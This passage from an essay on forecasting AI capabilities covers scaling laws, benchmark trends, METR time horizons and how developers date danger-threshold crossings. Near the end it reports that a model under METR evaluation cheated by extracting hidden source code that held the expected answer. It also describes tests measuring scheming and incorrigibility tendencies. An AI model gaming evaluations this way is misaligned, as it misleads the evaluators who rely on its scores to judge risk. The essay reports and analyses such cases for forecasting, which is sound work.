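Here $x$ is the loss, $y$ is the task score, and $f$ and $g$ are transformations such as an exponential. Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, came close to this. On the other 28, scores got worse as loss fell, changed direction, scattered widely, showed no trend or jumped suddenly.

They also found that the pattern for a given task can depend on the experiment. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores changed direction as loss improved in one study but followed a clean trend in another. The two studies differed in details such as the number of answer options. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, appeared to have no trend in one of the studies because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. The text used to measure loss also matters. When the researchers measured loss on web text, models trained on the RedPajama collection did better at the question-answering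 task CoQA than models with the same loss trained on the C4 collection. When they measured loss on computer code, the order reversed.

The 39% figure comes from one set of tasks and one set of choices, and better methods might raise it, so I would not treat it as a general success rate. Lourie, Hu and Cho make a similar concession, comparing these laws today to the time when neural networks were notoriously hard to train.

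Loss predicts capabilities much better when the training data is held fixed. The 2026 paper by Lourie, Cho and colleagues relies on another team's finding that models with the same training data and the same pretraining loss have the same capabilities, even if they differ in size, architecture or tokenizer. So a developer with a good loss forecast can say that its next model will perform like any existing model with that loss and training data. But a developer usually builds a bigger model to get a lower loss than any it has had before, so there is no existing model to compare it with.

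### Forecasts that have worked

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, avoided this problem by predicting hard tasks from easier ones. They collected the scores of 77 open models from 21 families on eight common benchmarks, which covered subjects including general knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. Three weighted combinations of these scores accounted for about 97% of the variation between models. The first, a sort of general ability, accounted for nearly 80% and rose steadily with the logarithm of training compute within each family.

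They then fitted an S-shaped curve from the combinations to the task they wanted to predict. In simplified notation,

$$Y = \sigma(w_1 S_1 + w_2 S_2 + w_3 S_3 + b)$$

where $Y$ is accuracy on the new task, $S_1$ to $S_3$ are the three combinations, the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ come from the fit, and $\sigma$ is a function that rises from 0 to 1 in an S shape.

They tried this on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had labelled emergent, fitting the curve to weaker models and testing it on stronger ones. For the two arithmetic tasks, they cut the compute limit for the weaker group to a quarter of its usual level, because too many models in that group already scored near perfect. The table converts their reported squared errors into typical misses, in points out of 100.

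| Task | Miss when predicting from training compute | Miss when predicting from other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 11 | 6 |
| Answering questions in Persian | 14 | 6 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 25 | 11 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 35 | 10 |

An error of ten points is still large, but the curves often predicted where the rise would occur using only models that scored slightly above chance. The team also published its fitted curves in May 2024, and their predictions held up that September on 20 newer models, including the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1.

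The method also worked on tests of agents, in which a model takes actions over many rounds. Ruan and colleagues fitted curves to weaker models and predicted the scores of GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench, a collection of such tests, to within about 1.5 points. On a second collection, AgentBoard, their prediction for GPT-4 was off by about 6 points. The fits put heavy weight on programming scores. This evidence is encouraging but thin, because there were only one or two models to predict on each collection.

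The method's main limit is that the new model must already exist, because someone has to run it on the eight easy benchmarks. Between training and release, the method could help an evaluator choose which expensive tests to run first, but a developer can't use it alone to predict what a planned model will do. The researchers tested only simple prompting and simple agent software, and they warn that their analysis doesn't account for benchmark questions that may have leaked into the training data.

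A forecast before training has to start from compute or something else that the developer can plan. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) tested how far such forecasts reach in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*. They looked at problems for which the model writes out its own answer, and scored the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. Their formula resembles the laws for loss:

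$$-\ln(\text{pass rate at } k) = E_0(k) + \frac{C_0(k)}{C^{\alpha(k)}}$$

$C$ is pretraining compute, and the other three quantities are constants fitted separately for each number of attempts. The researchers backtested this formula on the Pythia models. They held out the model trained with the most compute, which has 12 billion parameters, fitted the formula to models trained with less, and compared its forecast with the held-out result. They then repeated this, each time leaving more of the high-compute models out of the fit.

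On school mathematics problems, the forecasts were reliable only if the fit included models within about a factor of 100 of the target's compute, or about a factor of 30 for 10,000 attempts per problem. A hundredfold gap in compute is roughly one whole-number step in OpenAI's version numbers. By contrast, OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss across a 10,000-fold gap. Even within the reliable range, the error for one attempt was about 10% of the logarithm of the pass rate, so the forecast for a problem with a true pass rate of 2% could have been anywhere from 1.4% to 3%.

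The team found that the probability a model assigns to the benchmark's worked solutions was a steadier predictor. The constants relating this probability to the pass rate on the school problems barely changed when the researchers fitted them to models trained with 100,000 times less compute than the target. But the final forecasts were about as accurate as those based on compute, and a developer would have to measure the probability on the finished model or forecast it separately.

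These results come from one family of small models without post-training, tested on 128 problems per benchmark. At that sample size, a score of 50% has a standard error of more than four points from the random choice of problems alone. Harder problems may also behave differently. On the competition mathematics benchmark MATH, the fitted floor $E_0$ stayed at about 0.45 even with 10,000 attempts. Taken literally, this means no Pythia model of any size would solve more than about 64% of the problems.

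Small experiments take little compute, but they can mislead if researchers try too few combinations of hyperparameters, the settings that a developer chooses before training, such as the learning rate. Lourie, Cho and colleagues trained models with 4 to 34 million parameters. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations at each size, they saw no scaling law. They needed 256 to get an accurate one. They conclude that small experiments are a good way to learn how a design behaves as it scales, but that extrapolating the loss compounds small errors.

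### Average loss and answers about risk

Held and colleagues measured the gaps that average loss obscures by comparing the error on one kind of text with the error on another as compute $F$ grows:

$$G(F) = \frac{E_{\text{treatment}}(F)}{E_{\text{baseline}}(F)} = \gamma F^{\Delta\beta}$$

The constant $\gamma$ is the initial gap. The gap shrinks with scale if $\Delta\beta$ is negative and widens if it is positive. The team trained 255 models, 85 on each of three collections of text, using between $10^{18}$ and $10^{20}$ FLOP.

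In the models trained on openly licensed text, the gap between the loss on humanities questions and the loss on science and engineering questions shrank from 29% to no more than 5% at the top of the range. The models also improved on all the national varieties of written English, but the gap with American English narrowed for Canadian English and widened for Nigerian and Sri Lankan English. The models tended to improve faster on varieties with more speakers online.

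The researchers then used 154 sets of questions that Anthropic had created with the help of a language model to test for risky tendencies. They grouped the sets into five clusters and recorded the average probability that each model gave to the risky answers. This probability rose with compute for self-improvement, influence and self-replication, but mostly stayed flat or fell for scheming and incorrigibility (resisting correction by humans). In the models trained on the Nemotron collection, for example, the probability of incorrigible answers fell by 0.39 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute, while the probability of scheming answers rose by only 0.02 points.

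The overall loss did not reveal this split, but it is unclear how much the split tells us about danger. The study measured the probabilities that models assigned to answers before any post-training, which usually aims to change such answers. A model that assigns a high probability to a sentence about copying itself may be unable to do so. The largest models also used about 6,000 times less compute than Chinchilla. Relative performance can change quickly at that scale. In one set of runs, the models started out worse on Singaporean than on Nigerian English, and the order reversed before the end of the range. I would therefore put little weight on the flat line for scheming as a forecast for commercial models.

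### An early warning from inside the model

The forecasts so far compare one model with another. A developer might instead watch a single model during training for signs that an ability is about to appear. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested this on induction, the ability to find an earlier occurrence of the current token in a passage and predict that whatever followed it then will follow it again. Models tend to acquire this ability suddenly.

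Induction has a known precursor, a component called a previous-token head, which passes information from each token to the next. Howe trained 30 small two-layer models that differed only in their random starting points. All of them acquired induction between steps 5,650 and 7,400 of training. The precursor crossed a fixed threshold a median of 975 steps before induction appeared, about 15% of the steps up to that point. Models that formed the precursor earlier also acquired induction earlier, with a rank correlation of 0.977.

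The loss curve ranked the models equally well, also with a correlation of 0.977. Howe favored the loss rule by choosing its threshold with knowledge of the results, but the rule's median warning was still only 50 steps, so it was effectively detecting the jump as it happened. A high correlation therefore doesn't show that a signal gives anyone time to act.

To test for false alarms, Howe also trained 15 models that could not learn induction. Ten saw text without the necessary repetition, and five had only one layer. None set off the alarm. Howe then froze the rule and applied it to new models. The predicted interval contained the actual moment in 10 of 10 runs with a wider network and in 9 of 10 runs on a different artificial language.

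The alarm failed when Howe deliberately tried to break it. In a third language, the precursor helped predict text even when the model could not learn induction, and the alarm went off in all 10 models that were blocked from learning it. Requiring a behavioural sign of copying alongside the precursor removed these false alarms. The original rule of adding about 975 steps also failed when Howe halved the learning rate, which more than doubled the gap between the alarm and the jump. But the alarm consistently came about 84% of the way to the jump, and a rule based on this fraction succeeded on all five runs of a new test.

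In experiments on small networks learning other tasks, Howe found that the alarm with the fewest false positives under ordinary training gave no warning once the training recipe changed. That would be a serious problem for a developer that changes its recipe with each generation of models.

This is one preprint about one ability in tiny models, and its author registered the tests in advance in a personal public repository. Howe claims no more than that and lists what is missing for the largest models. Nobody knows the precursors of most abilities that people worry about. A large developer also trains its biggest model once, so it has no set of 30 similar runs for learning the timing and no deliberately blocked copies for counting false alarms.

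## Forecasting benchmark scores from trends over time

A forecaster can also ignore loss, plot the best benchmark scores against model release dates and extend the trend. This takes only published scores and release dates, so outsiders can do it even when a developer keeps its compute and model size secret. The date stands in for whatever improves over time, such as training budgets, algorithms, post-training and the software around the model. The method forecasts the best score that any model will reach by a given date, rather than the score of a particular model that a company is planning.

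### An index of many tests

The method looks best when the line runs through many tests at once. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale, and Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind it. They assume that each model $m$ has a capability $C_m$, that each benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$, and that the score depends on the gap between them:

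$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function as in Ruan and colleagues' formula, and $\alpha_b$ sets how steeply it rises on that benchmark. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The team fitted all the values together to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be compared if other models were tested on both of the benchmarks used for them.

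The fit does not use dates, but when the researchers plotted the capabilities of record-setting models against their release dates, they got roughly a straight line. It rose by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

Scores on a single test would not follow a straight line even if capability rose steadily. Suppose an invented benchmark has a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 4, and capability rises from 1 to 3 by half a unit each year. The yearly scores are 2%, 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. A forecaster who extends a line through the first two scores expects 22% the next year, which is 28 points too low. A forecaster who uses the second and third scores correctly expects 88% the next year, but then an impossible 126% the year after. The index avoids most of this problem because harder tests determine more of a model's score as it nears the maximum on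 easier ones.

Averaging also reduces the effect of quirks in single tests. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the index predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. If each test were off by 10 points for unrelated reasons, an average of 16 tests would be off by about 2.5. But, as with training loss, the average hardly changes when a model suddenly improves at one skill, such as hacking.

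The researchers also tested their trend line on past data. A forecast made in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year. That was the worst time to make one, because reasoning models were about to appear, and they set every record after the cutoff. In hindsight, the best fit has a break in April 2024, when growth rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. A forecast using only the earlier slope would have been about 0.34 units too low after a year, which is about 60% of the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

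Such a break is difficult to spot as it happens. In simulations, the team's detector could find a doubling of the pace within two or three months, but it also raised an alarm in 38% of the simulations with no change.

A current example is Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that it scored 174 on the index, which uses a different scale from the paper's. This beat the previous record, GPT-6 Astra's 169, and was higher than the trend for reasoning models predicted. They call the result "just one data point", which is sensible given the detector's record.

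The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that a small increase in a benchmark score can reflect a large gain in ability, and vice versa. If so, the index could rise in a straight line while ability speeds up or slows down. The line can still be useful for predicting the next index score, but it is less useful for predicting what people will be able to do with the model that gets that score.

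### Six methods tested on the past

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct comparison of forecasts based on release date and forecasts based on compute. They backtested six methods on 38 language models and six benchmarks, fitting each method to earlier models and predicting the scores of later ones. They measured error only on models that had set a record.

Two of the methods predicted the score directly from compute or date. The other four first predicted a measure of general ability and then converted it into a score. One measure, which Ruan and colleagues had used in their forecasts, was the main factor behind a model's scores on many benchmarks. The other was the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. The table gives each method's typical error in points out of 100.

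| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through the Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through the general factor | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The best method started from the release date and had an error of 8.2 points, against 11.9 for compute alone. The date did better than compute only when the researchers added the intermediate step, and a direct forecast from the date was slightly worse than one from compute. The compute figures covered only pretraining, so they left out any compute used for post-training. Few models set records, and some test periods lasted only two months, so differences of a point or two in the table mean little.

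The team used the date and the Elo rating for their real forecasts. The general factor had done better, but some leading models lack the necessary benchmark scores, while nearly every one has an Elo rating. The team couldn't use compute because most leading developers no longer publish it.

### The forecasts for January 2026

In February 2025, the team predicted scores on three tests for agents: SWE-bench Verified, Cybench and RE-Bench. Cybench has hacking challenges, and RE-Bench has machine-learning engineering tasks on which a score of 1 matches human experts. For the first two tests, the team made a low forecast and a high one. The low forecast assumed simple agent software with a command line, a Python shell and a file editor. They fitted the high forecast to the best published results.

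| Test | Low forecast, January 2026 | High forecast, January 2026 | Milestone | Expected date (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 90%, high forecast | March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 90%, high forecast | December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | none | 1, the expert level | December 2026 (August 2025 to May 2033) |

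OpenAI's February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified allows a rough check of the first row. The audit covered the 138 problems, 27.6% of the set, that models often failed to solve. This suggests that leading models solved the other 72% fairly reliably, so the best scores were much nearer to 87% than to 54%. The high forecast was therefore about right for the best available agents. However, the two forecasts are 33 points apart, so the result was likely to fall near or between them.

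The audit also makes the grade less meaningful. OpenAI found that at least 59.4% of those 138 problems, or about 82, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. These make up about 16% of the whole set, so a model that fixed every bug correctly but failed wherever the tests were faulty would score about 84%, which is below the high forecast. OpenAI also found that some of the problems were in the training data of leading models. A score of 87% might therefore have made the forecast come true only because a model had memorized answers.

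On Cybench the two forecasts are only 11 points apart. Pimpale and colleagues think this is because people had put much less work into getting good results on it, so the high forecast was probably too low. They also warn that they fitted nearly everything to models that improved mainly through pretraining, and that reasoning models might progress faster than they predicted.

### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, uses a measure that is not capped at 100%. Its 2025 paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs models on the same tasks. A model with a five-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person five hours. The horizon does not measure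 how long the model works.

METR found that horizons grow exponentially. If the horizon is $H_0$ today and doubles every $d$ days, then after $t$ days it is

$$H(t) = H_0 \cdot 2^{t/d}$$

The value of $d$ depends on which years the forecaster fits. In its January 2026 estimates, METR (2026) got a doubling time of about 196 days from all models since 2019, and 89 days from models since 2024. The table extends both trends from the roughly five hours that METR measured for Claude Opus 4.5.

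| Models used in the fit | Doubling time | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 18 hours | 66 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 86 hours | about 1,470 hours |

After two years, the slower trend gives less than two working weeks and the faster one about 37. Both are reasonable fits to the same data. A long window includes more models, but some come from years when developers built models differently. A short window is more current, but only a handful of models determine its slope. When METR changed its tasks in January, most of its new estimates fell within the old error ranges, but the trend still changed.

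In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes her 14 January 2026 forecast of the longest time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours, but she suspected that progress had sped up, so she raised her median to 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of about 40. Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. By 5 March Cotra, who now works at METR, thought her forecast was much too conservative, though she did not take the 12-hour estimate literally.

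Panels of experts have made the same kind of error. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and forecasters with good records, concluded in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. The forecasters who missed the MMLU score by ten points had also guessed too low. When forecasts keep coming in too low, a forecaster should probably raise the next one, but that correction will be wrong once progress slows.

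### One model with several scores

A benchmark score depends on both the model and how evaluators run the test. Forecasts from trends leave out how the test is run, which evaluators can change much faster than a developer can build a new model.

Elicitation can raise a benchmark score as much as a new generation of models. Pimpale and colleagues got about 33% on SWE-bench Verified from Claude 3.5 Sonnet with simple software. The best public entry using the same model scored 62.2%, thanks to software built for the test. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve completely, ARC Prize published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day in September 2026. The model scored 62.7% with the standard software that ARC Prize uses to compare companies, and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in memory. A forecast of 80% would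 have missed both scores by at least 17 points.

Good elicitation is also expensive, so published scores can be well below what a model can do. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had an agent build an iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store, which cost about $1,000 and involved one avoidable human intervention. An experiment in which Claude agents wrote a C compiler cost about $20,000. Repeating runs like these hundreds of times, as a benchmark requires, would be too expensive.

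Scores can also overstate ability. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a task specified precisely enough for a benchmark is also specified precisely enough for a developer to train on. If developers do so, the trend in scores can continue even if the underlying ability does not keep up.

Errors are common even in respected benchmarks. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath, its collection of very hard mathematics problems, after finding errors that affected 42% of them. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* on Epoch AI's latest reviews of other people's benchmarks. One passed, three were flawed, and four did not come with enough information for a verdict. Scores from before and after a correction are not comparable, so they cannot be treated as a single trend.

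The remaining difficulty is that models come to solve nearly all the tasks in a test. By February 2026, METR (2026) described even its enlarged set of tasks as "nearly saturated". The horizon is the task length at which a model's success rate falls to one half, and METR can estimate it precisely only with plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than that. METR had few tasks longer than Opus 4.6's horizon, and it had often estimated how long those take humans instead of measuring it. The 95% interval therefore ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range that covers nearly a year of progress on the faster trend.

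GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI gave METR to test before its release in June 2026, was harder still to measure. METR (2026) caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its horizon was 11, 71 or over 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the attempts in which it cheated. The lowest figure counts them as failures and the highest counts them as successes. Going from 11 to 270 hours takes 4.6 doublings, which is over 13 months on the fast trend and about two and a half years on the slow one. A scoring choice can therefore change the measured horizon by more than the error in a year-ahead forecast.

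By September METR was relying on five hard tasks for its own tests of Claude Opus 5.5. In November it replaced its chart with one based on longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the title of this update that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

### How far to trust the line

The case for planning by trends is that they have been more accurate than one would expect from the arguments against them. Even from the worst possible starting point, the index forecast was only slightly low a year later. The best backtested method was off by about 8 points. Several companies are also close together at the top, so a failed training run at one would barely change a forecast of the best model. In October, for example, Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied with Claude Fable 5.1 on the index, just behind the leaders. These forecasts are probably accurate enough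 for a school system or a software company planning a year ahead.

The weakness of extrapolating a trend is that it ignores what causes the trend. According to Bogaart and colleagues, additions of new AI computing capacity grew about sixfold in 2023 and have grown about 2.5 times a year since. Hardware alone would have suggested slower progress in 2024, but the index rose faster, probably because of a new method, reasoning models. Developers got some of that gain by moving a larger share of compute into post-training, and they can't keep raising that share forever. The trend since 2024 may therefore flatten when the share stops rising.

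A trend may also hold for only some kinds of work. Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, which makes reinforcement learning easy to apply. METR's November update included tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Extrapolating from the programming scores would not have predicted either result.

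Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a stronger objection based on records of work inside AI companies. He estimates that agents reach an 80% success rate on research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The horizons inferred from benchmark trends are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR measures task length by timing skilled people who are new to the problem, and an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. Adjusting for a tenfold difference would still leave the benchmark horizons three to four times as long.

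The gap also depends on the success rate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents' success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours doubled from 23% in March to 46% by October. At a success rate of roughly 50%, then, the horizon inside OpenAI is a few hours, not a few minutes. Naam is right that benchmark horizons should not be read as the length of job that someone can hand over, but his evidence does not show that progress has stalled.

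The largest uncertainty about the next few years is whether AI systems are now speeding up AI research, which would change the slope of the trend again. METR investigated this at Anthropic in autumn 2026. Naam reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's internal capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and its judgement that AI-assisted research probably accounted for most of the difference by October 2026. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the speedup. The two explanations lead to different forecasts, because spending has to stop growing at some point, whereas research that speeds itself up might not slow down for some time. Outsiders cannot settle the matter yet. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic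 redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative.

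## From benchmark scores to danger thresholds: how a crossing is declared and dated

Predicting when a model will become dangerous takes more than a correct forecast of its benchmark score or time horizon. Someone also has to decide what level of ability is dangerous and whether a given model has reached it. The largest developers make both decisions themselves, under published safety frameworks that commit them to stronger safeguards once a model crosses a capability threshold. A forecast of the crossing date is therefore partly a forecast of what a company's staff will conclude about the model.

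### What the thresholds describe

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High threshold significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm and needs adequate safeguards before release. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A model at the Critical threshold brings a new kind of threat and needs safeguards even during development. OpenAI (2026) said in May that this framework remained the foundation of its approach.

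Anthropic sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for new ones. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also uses capability levels, called Critical Capability Levels. The table paraphrases some of these thresholds. The CB-1 wording comes from *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on Anthropic's policy. The Google DeepMind row uses the 2025 version of its framework, as quoted in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026).

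| Threshold | What the model would make possible |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, High | People with basic relevant training get meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with unlimited use of the tools of 2021 |
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, Critical | An expert can develop a highly dangerous new threat, or the model and its equipment can make a biological threat without human help |
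| OpenAI, cybersecurity, High | The model removes a bottleneck for attackers, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity, Critical | Without human help, the model finds unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and builds working attacks, or it invents and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with basic technical backgrounds get significant help in making and using weapons that could cause catastrophic damage |
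| Anthropic, CB-2 | The model can replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon |
| Google DeepMind, cyber uplift level 1 | The model helps with high-impact cyberattacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |

Most of these thresholds describe what a person could do with the model's help, and none is a score. Evaluators can't test that help directly, because doing so would mean asking a novice to make a pathogen. OpenAI's biology tests instead ask about five stages of making a weapon, from the initial idea to its release, and include questions on troubleshooting laboratory work. A high score is evidence that the model has the knowledge a novice would need, but the novice might still fail to carry out its advice.

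The thresholds also contain words that careful readers could interpret differently, such as "meaningful", "many" and "reasonably hardened". In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. The researchers conclude that vague commitments make company decisions hard to predict. They graded only the written frameworks, so a company with a vague document could still be careful in practice, but outsiders trying to forecast its decisions have mostly the document to go on.

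Some thresholds are more concrete. Jackson and colleagues quote one from the startup Magic, which a model crosses if it makes finding unknown flaws at least ten times cheaper for an expert attacker. OpenAI gives two alternative signs that a model has reached Critical in self-improvement. The first is a research agent better than any human scientist. The second is that the model causes a full generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustains this for several months. The second sign is easier to check than anything in the table, but OpenAI calls it a lagging indicator because the speedup must last for months before anyone can confirm it.

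### How staff reach a verdict

OpenAI starts with automated tests. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score that staff choose beforehand as a sign that the model may have reached a dangerous level. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, which can ask for slower and more expensive evidence, such as laboratory studies or attacks by human experts. The group then recommends a verdict and safeguards, which the company's leadership accepts or rejects. OpenAI's framework calls the verdict a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Google DeepMind (2025) likewise describes holistic assessments that end in explicit decisions about whether a risk is acceptable. Those decisions depend on how much risk the company is willing to take, which no test of the model can measure.

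To estimate what an attacker could do with a model, OpenAI tests a version that rarely refuses, at its strongest settings and with the best available software. It still treats the results of any single round of testing as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, because people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release. A finding that a model is below a danger threshold can therefore become wrong without any change to the model. If someone writes software that lets attackers do enough with the model to reach the threshold, the crossing happens that day, when the developer may not be testing the model.

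A company can also change the threshold. Anthropic (2026) lists four versions of its policy that took effect between 24 February and 26 May 2026, the last of which revised CB-2. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the older wording covered helping expert-backed teams with moderate resources, while the newer wording requires the model to replace world-leading specialists. Anthropic calls this a clarification. Two weeks later it released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Their system card (the developer's report on its tests) states that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" but has not crossed CB-2.

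Anthropic may be right that the revision only expressed what it had meant all along. But someone who forecast in April that a model would cross CB-2 by the summer could have predicted the model's abilities correctly and still been wrong about what Anthropic would announce. The verdict made less practical difference than it might seem, because Anthropic added protections for both kinds of weapon anyway, according to the news site gentic.news.

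### Acting on "cannot rule out"

Developers often strengthen safeguards before they are sure a model has crossed a danger threshold. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it activated its stricter AI Safety Level 3 protections while uncertain whether the model had met the threshold for them. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards in June 2025 as its models approached the High threshold in biology.

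The reasoning is the same as for buying insurance. Suppose a developer rates the harm from unnecessary safeguards at 1 and the harm from a missed crossing at 20. If $p$ is the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, the expected harm from doing nothing is $20p$, which is more than 1 whenever $p$ is above 5%. On these ratings, the developer should add safeguards long before it thinks a crossing is likely. The right cutoff depends on the two ratings, and companies can reasonably disagree about them.

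The probability at which a company acts has a large effect on the date it announces. Suppose evaluators' estimate of when a crossing will happen follows a bell curve centered on month 14, with a standard deviation of 4 months. A company that acts when the probability of a crossing reaches 5% will act in month 7. One that waits for 50% will act in month 14, and one that waits for 95% will act in month 21. The earliest and latest announcements are 14 months apart, although all three companies have the same models and the same evidence.

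gentic.news points out a bias in the other direction. If a company declares a crossing only when it has positive evidence, then weak tests produce verdicts of "not crossed", however dangerous the model is. The article suggests intermediate warning levels so that uncertainty leads to caution instead. In April 2026 Google DeepMind added a new kind of level in some areas, Tracked Capability Levels, to its framework. The company had already said that it applies safeguards before a model reaches a critical level.

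### Working out a crossing date

For an ability that grows exponentially, the calculation needs only three numbers. $H_0$ is the current level, $H^*$ is the level the threshold requires, and $d$ is the doubling time. As in METR's trend, the level after $t$ months is $H_0 \cdot 2^{t/d}$. Setting this equal to $H^*$ and solving for $t$ gives the time until the crossing:

$$t^* = d \cdot \log_2\left(\frac{H^*}{H_0}\right)$$

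The logarithm is the number of doublings still to go. The formula only works with a numerical threshold, and most of the thresholds in the table can't be turned into numbers. One threshold in Meta's framework, also quoted by Jackson and colleagues, comes closer. It describes a model that automatically finds and exploits flaws in popular, well-protected software that would take teams of human experts a month or more to find. One expert works about 160 hours in a month. If the best models could handle cyber tasks of 20 hours (an invented figure), that length would have to grow by a factor of eight, or three doublings, to reach 160 hours.

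Meta's text does not give the size of the team, however. A month's work is 160 hours for one expert and 320 for two, so the threshold is vague by a factor of two, and the higher figure takes one more doubling to reach. The two doubling times in the table are the UK AI Security Institute's estimates for cyber tasks.

| Reading of the threshold | Doublings to go | Crossing if the doubling time is 8 months | Crossing if it is 4.7 months |
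|---|---|---|---|
| One expert for a month, 160 hours | 3 | 24 months | 14 months |
| Two experts for a month, 320 hours | 4 | 32 months | 19 months |

The possible dates run from 14 to 32 months away, even though the forecaster knows the current level exactly. Vague wording that leaves the threshold uncertain by a factor of two shifts the date by one doubling time, however distant the threshold is. An error in the doubling time matters more when more doublings remain. With three left, the choice between 4.7 and 8 months changes the date by about ten months. With one left, it changes the date by only 3.3 months, less than the shift of at least 4.7 months from the vague wording. Better trend data would therefore help most with distant thresholds, and clearer wording would help most with those that models are about to cross.

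The current level is uncertain too. METR's interval for the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 spanned 3.6 doublings. If a cyber measurement were equally uncertain, the crossing date would be uncertain by 17 months at the faster pace and 29 months at the slower one. Elicitation also affects the current level, so if better software lets the same model handle tasks twice as long, the crossing comes one doubling time earlier.

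The formula also assumes that a model will cross the threshold once it can handle long enough tasks. But a model could handle 160-hour tasks in ordinary software and still fail against a well-protected system, where the difficulty comes from the defences rather than the length of the task.

### The cyber record

The doubling times in the table show how fast an official estimate can change. The AI Security Institute first estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubled every 8 months. It later revised this to 4.7 months, and new models then exceeded even the faster trend. For a threshold three doublings away, the revision alone moved the projected crossing from 24 months away to about 14, and the newer models suggest that 14 months was still too long.

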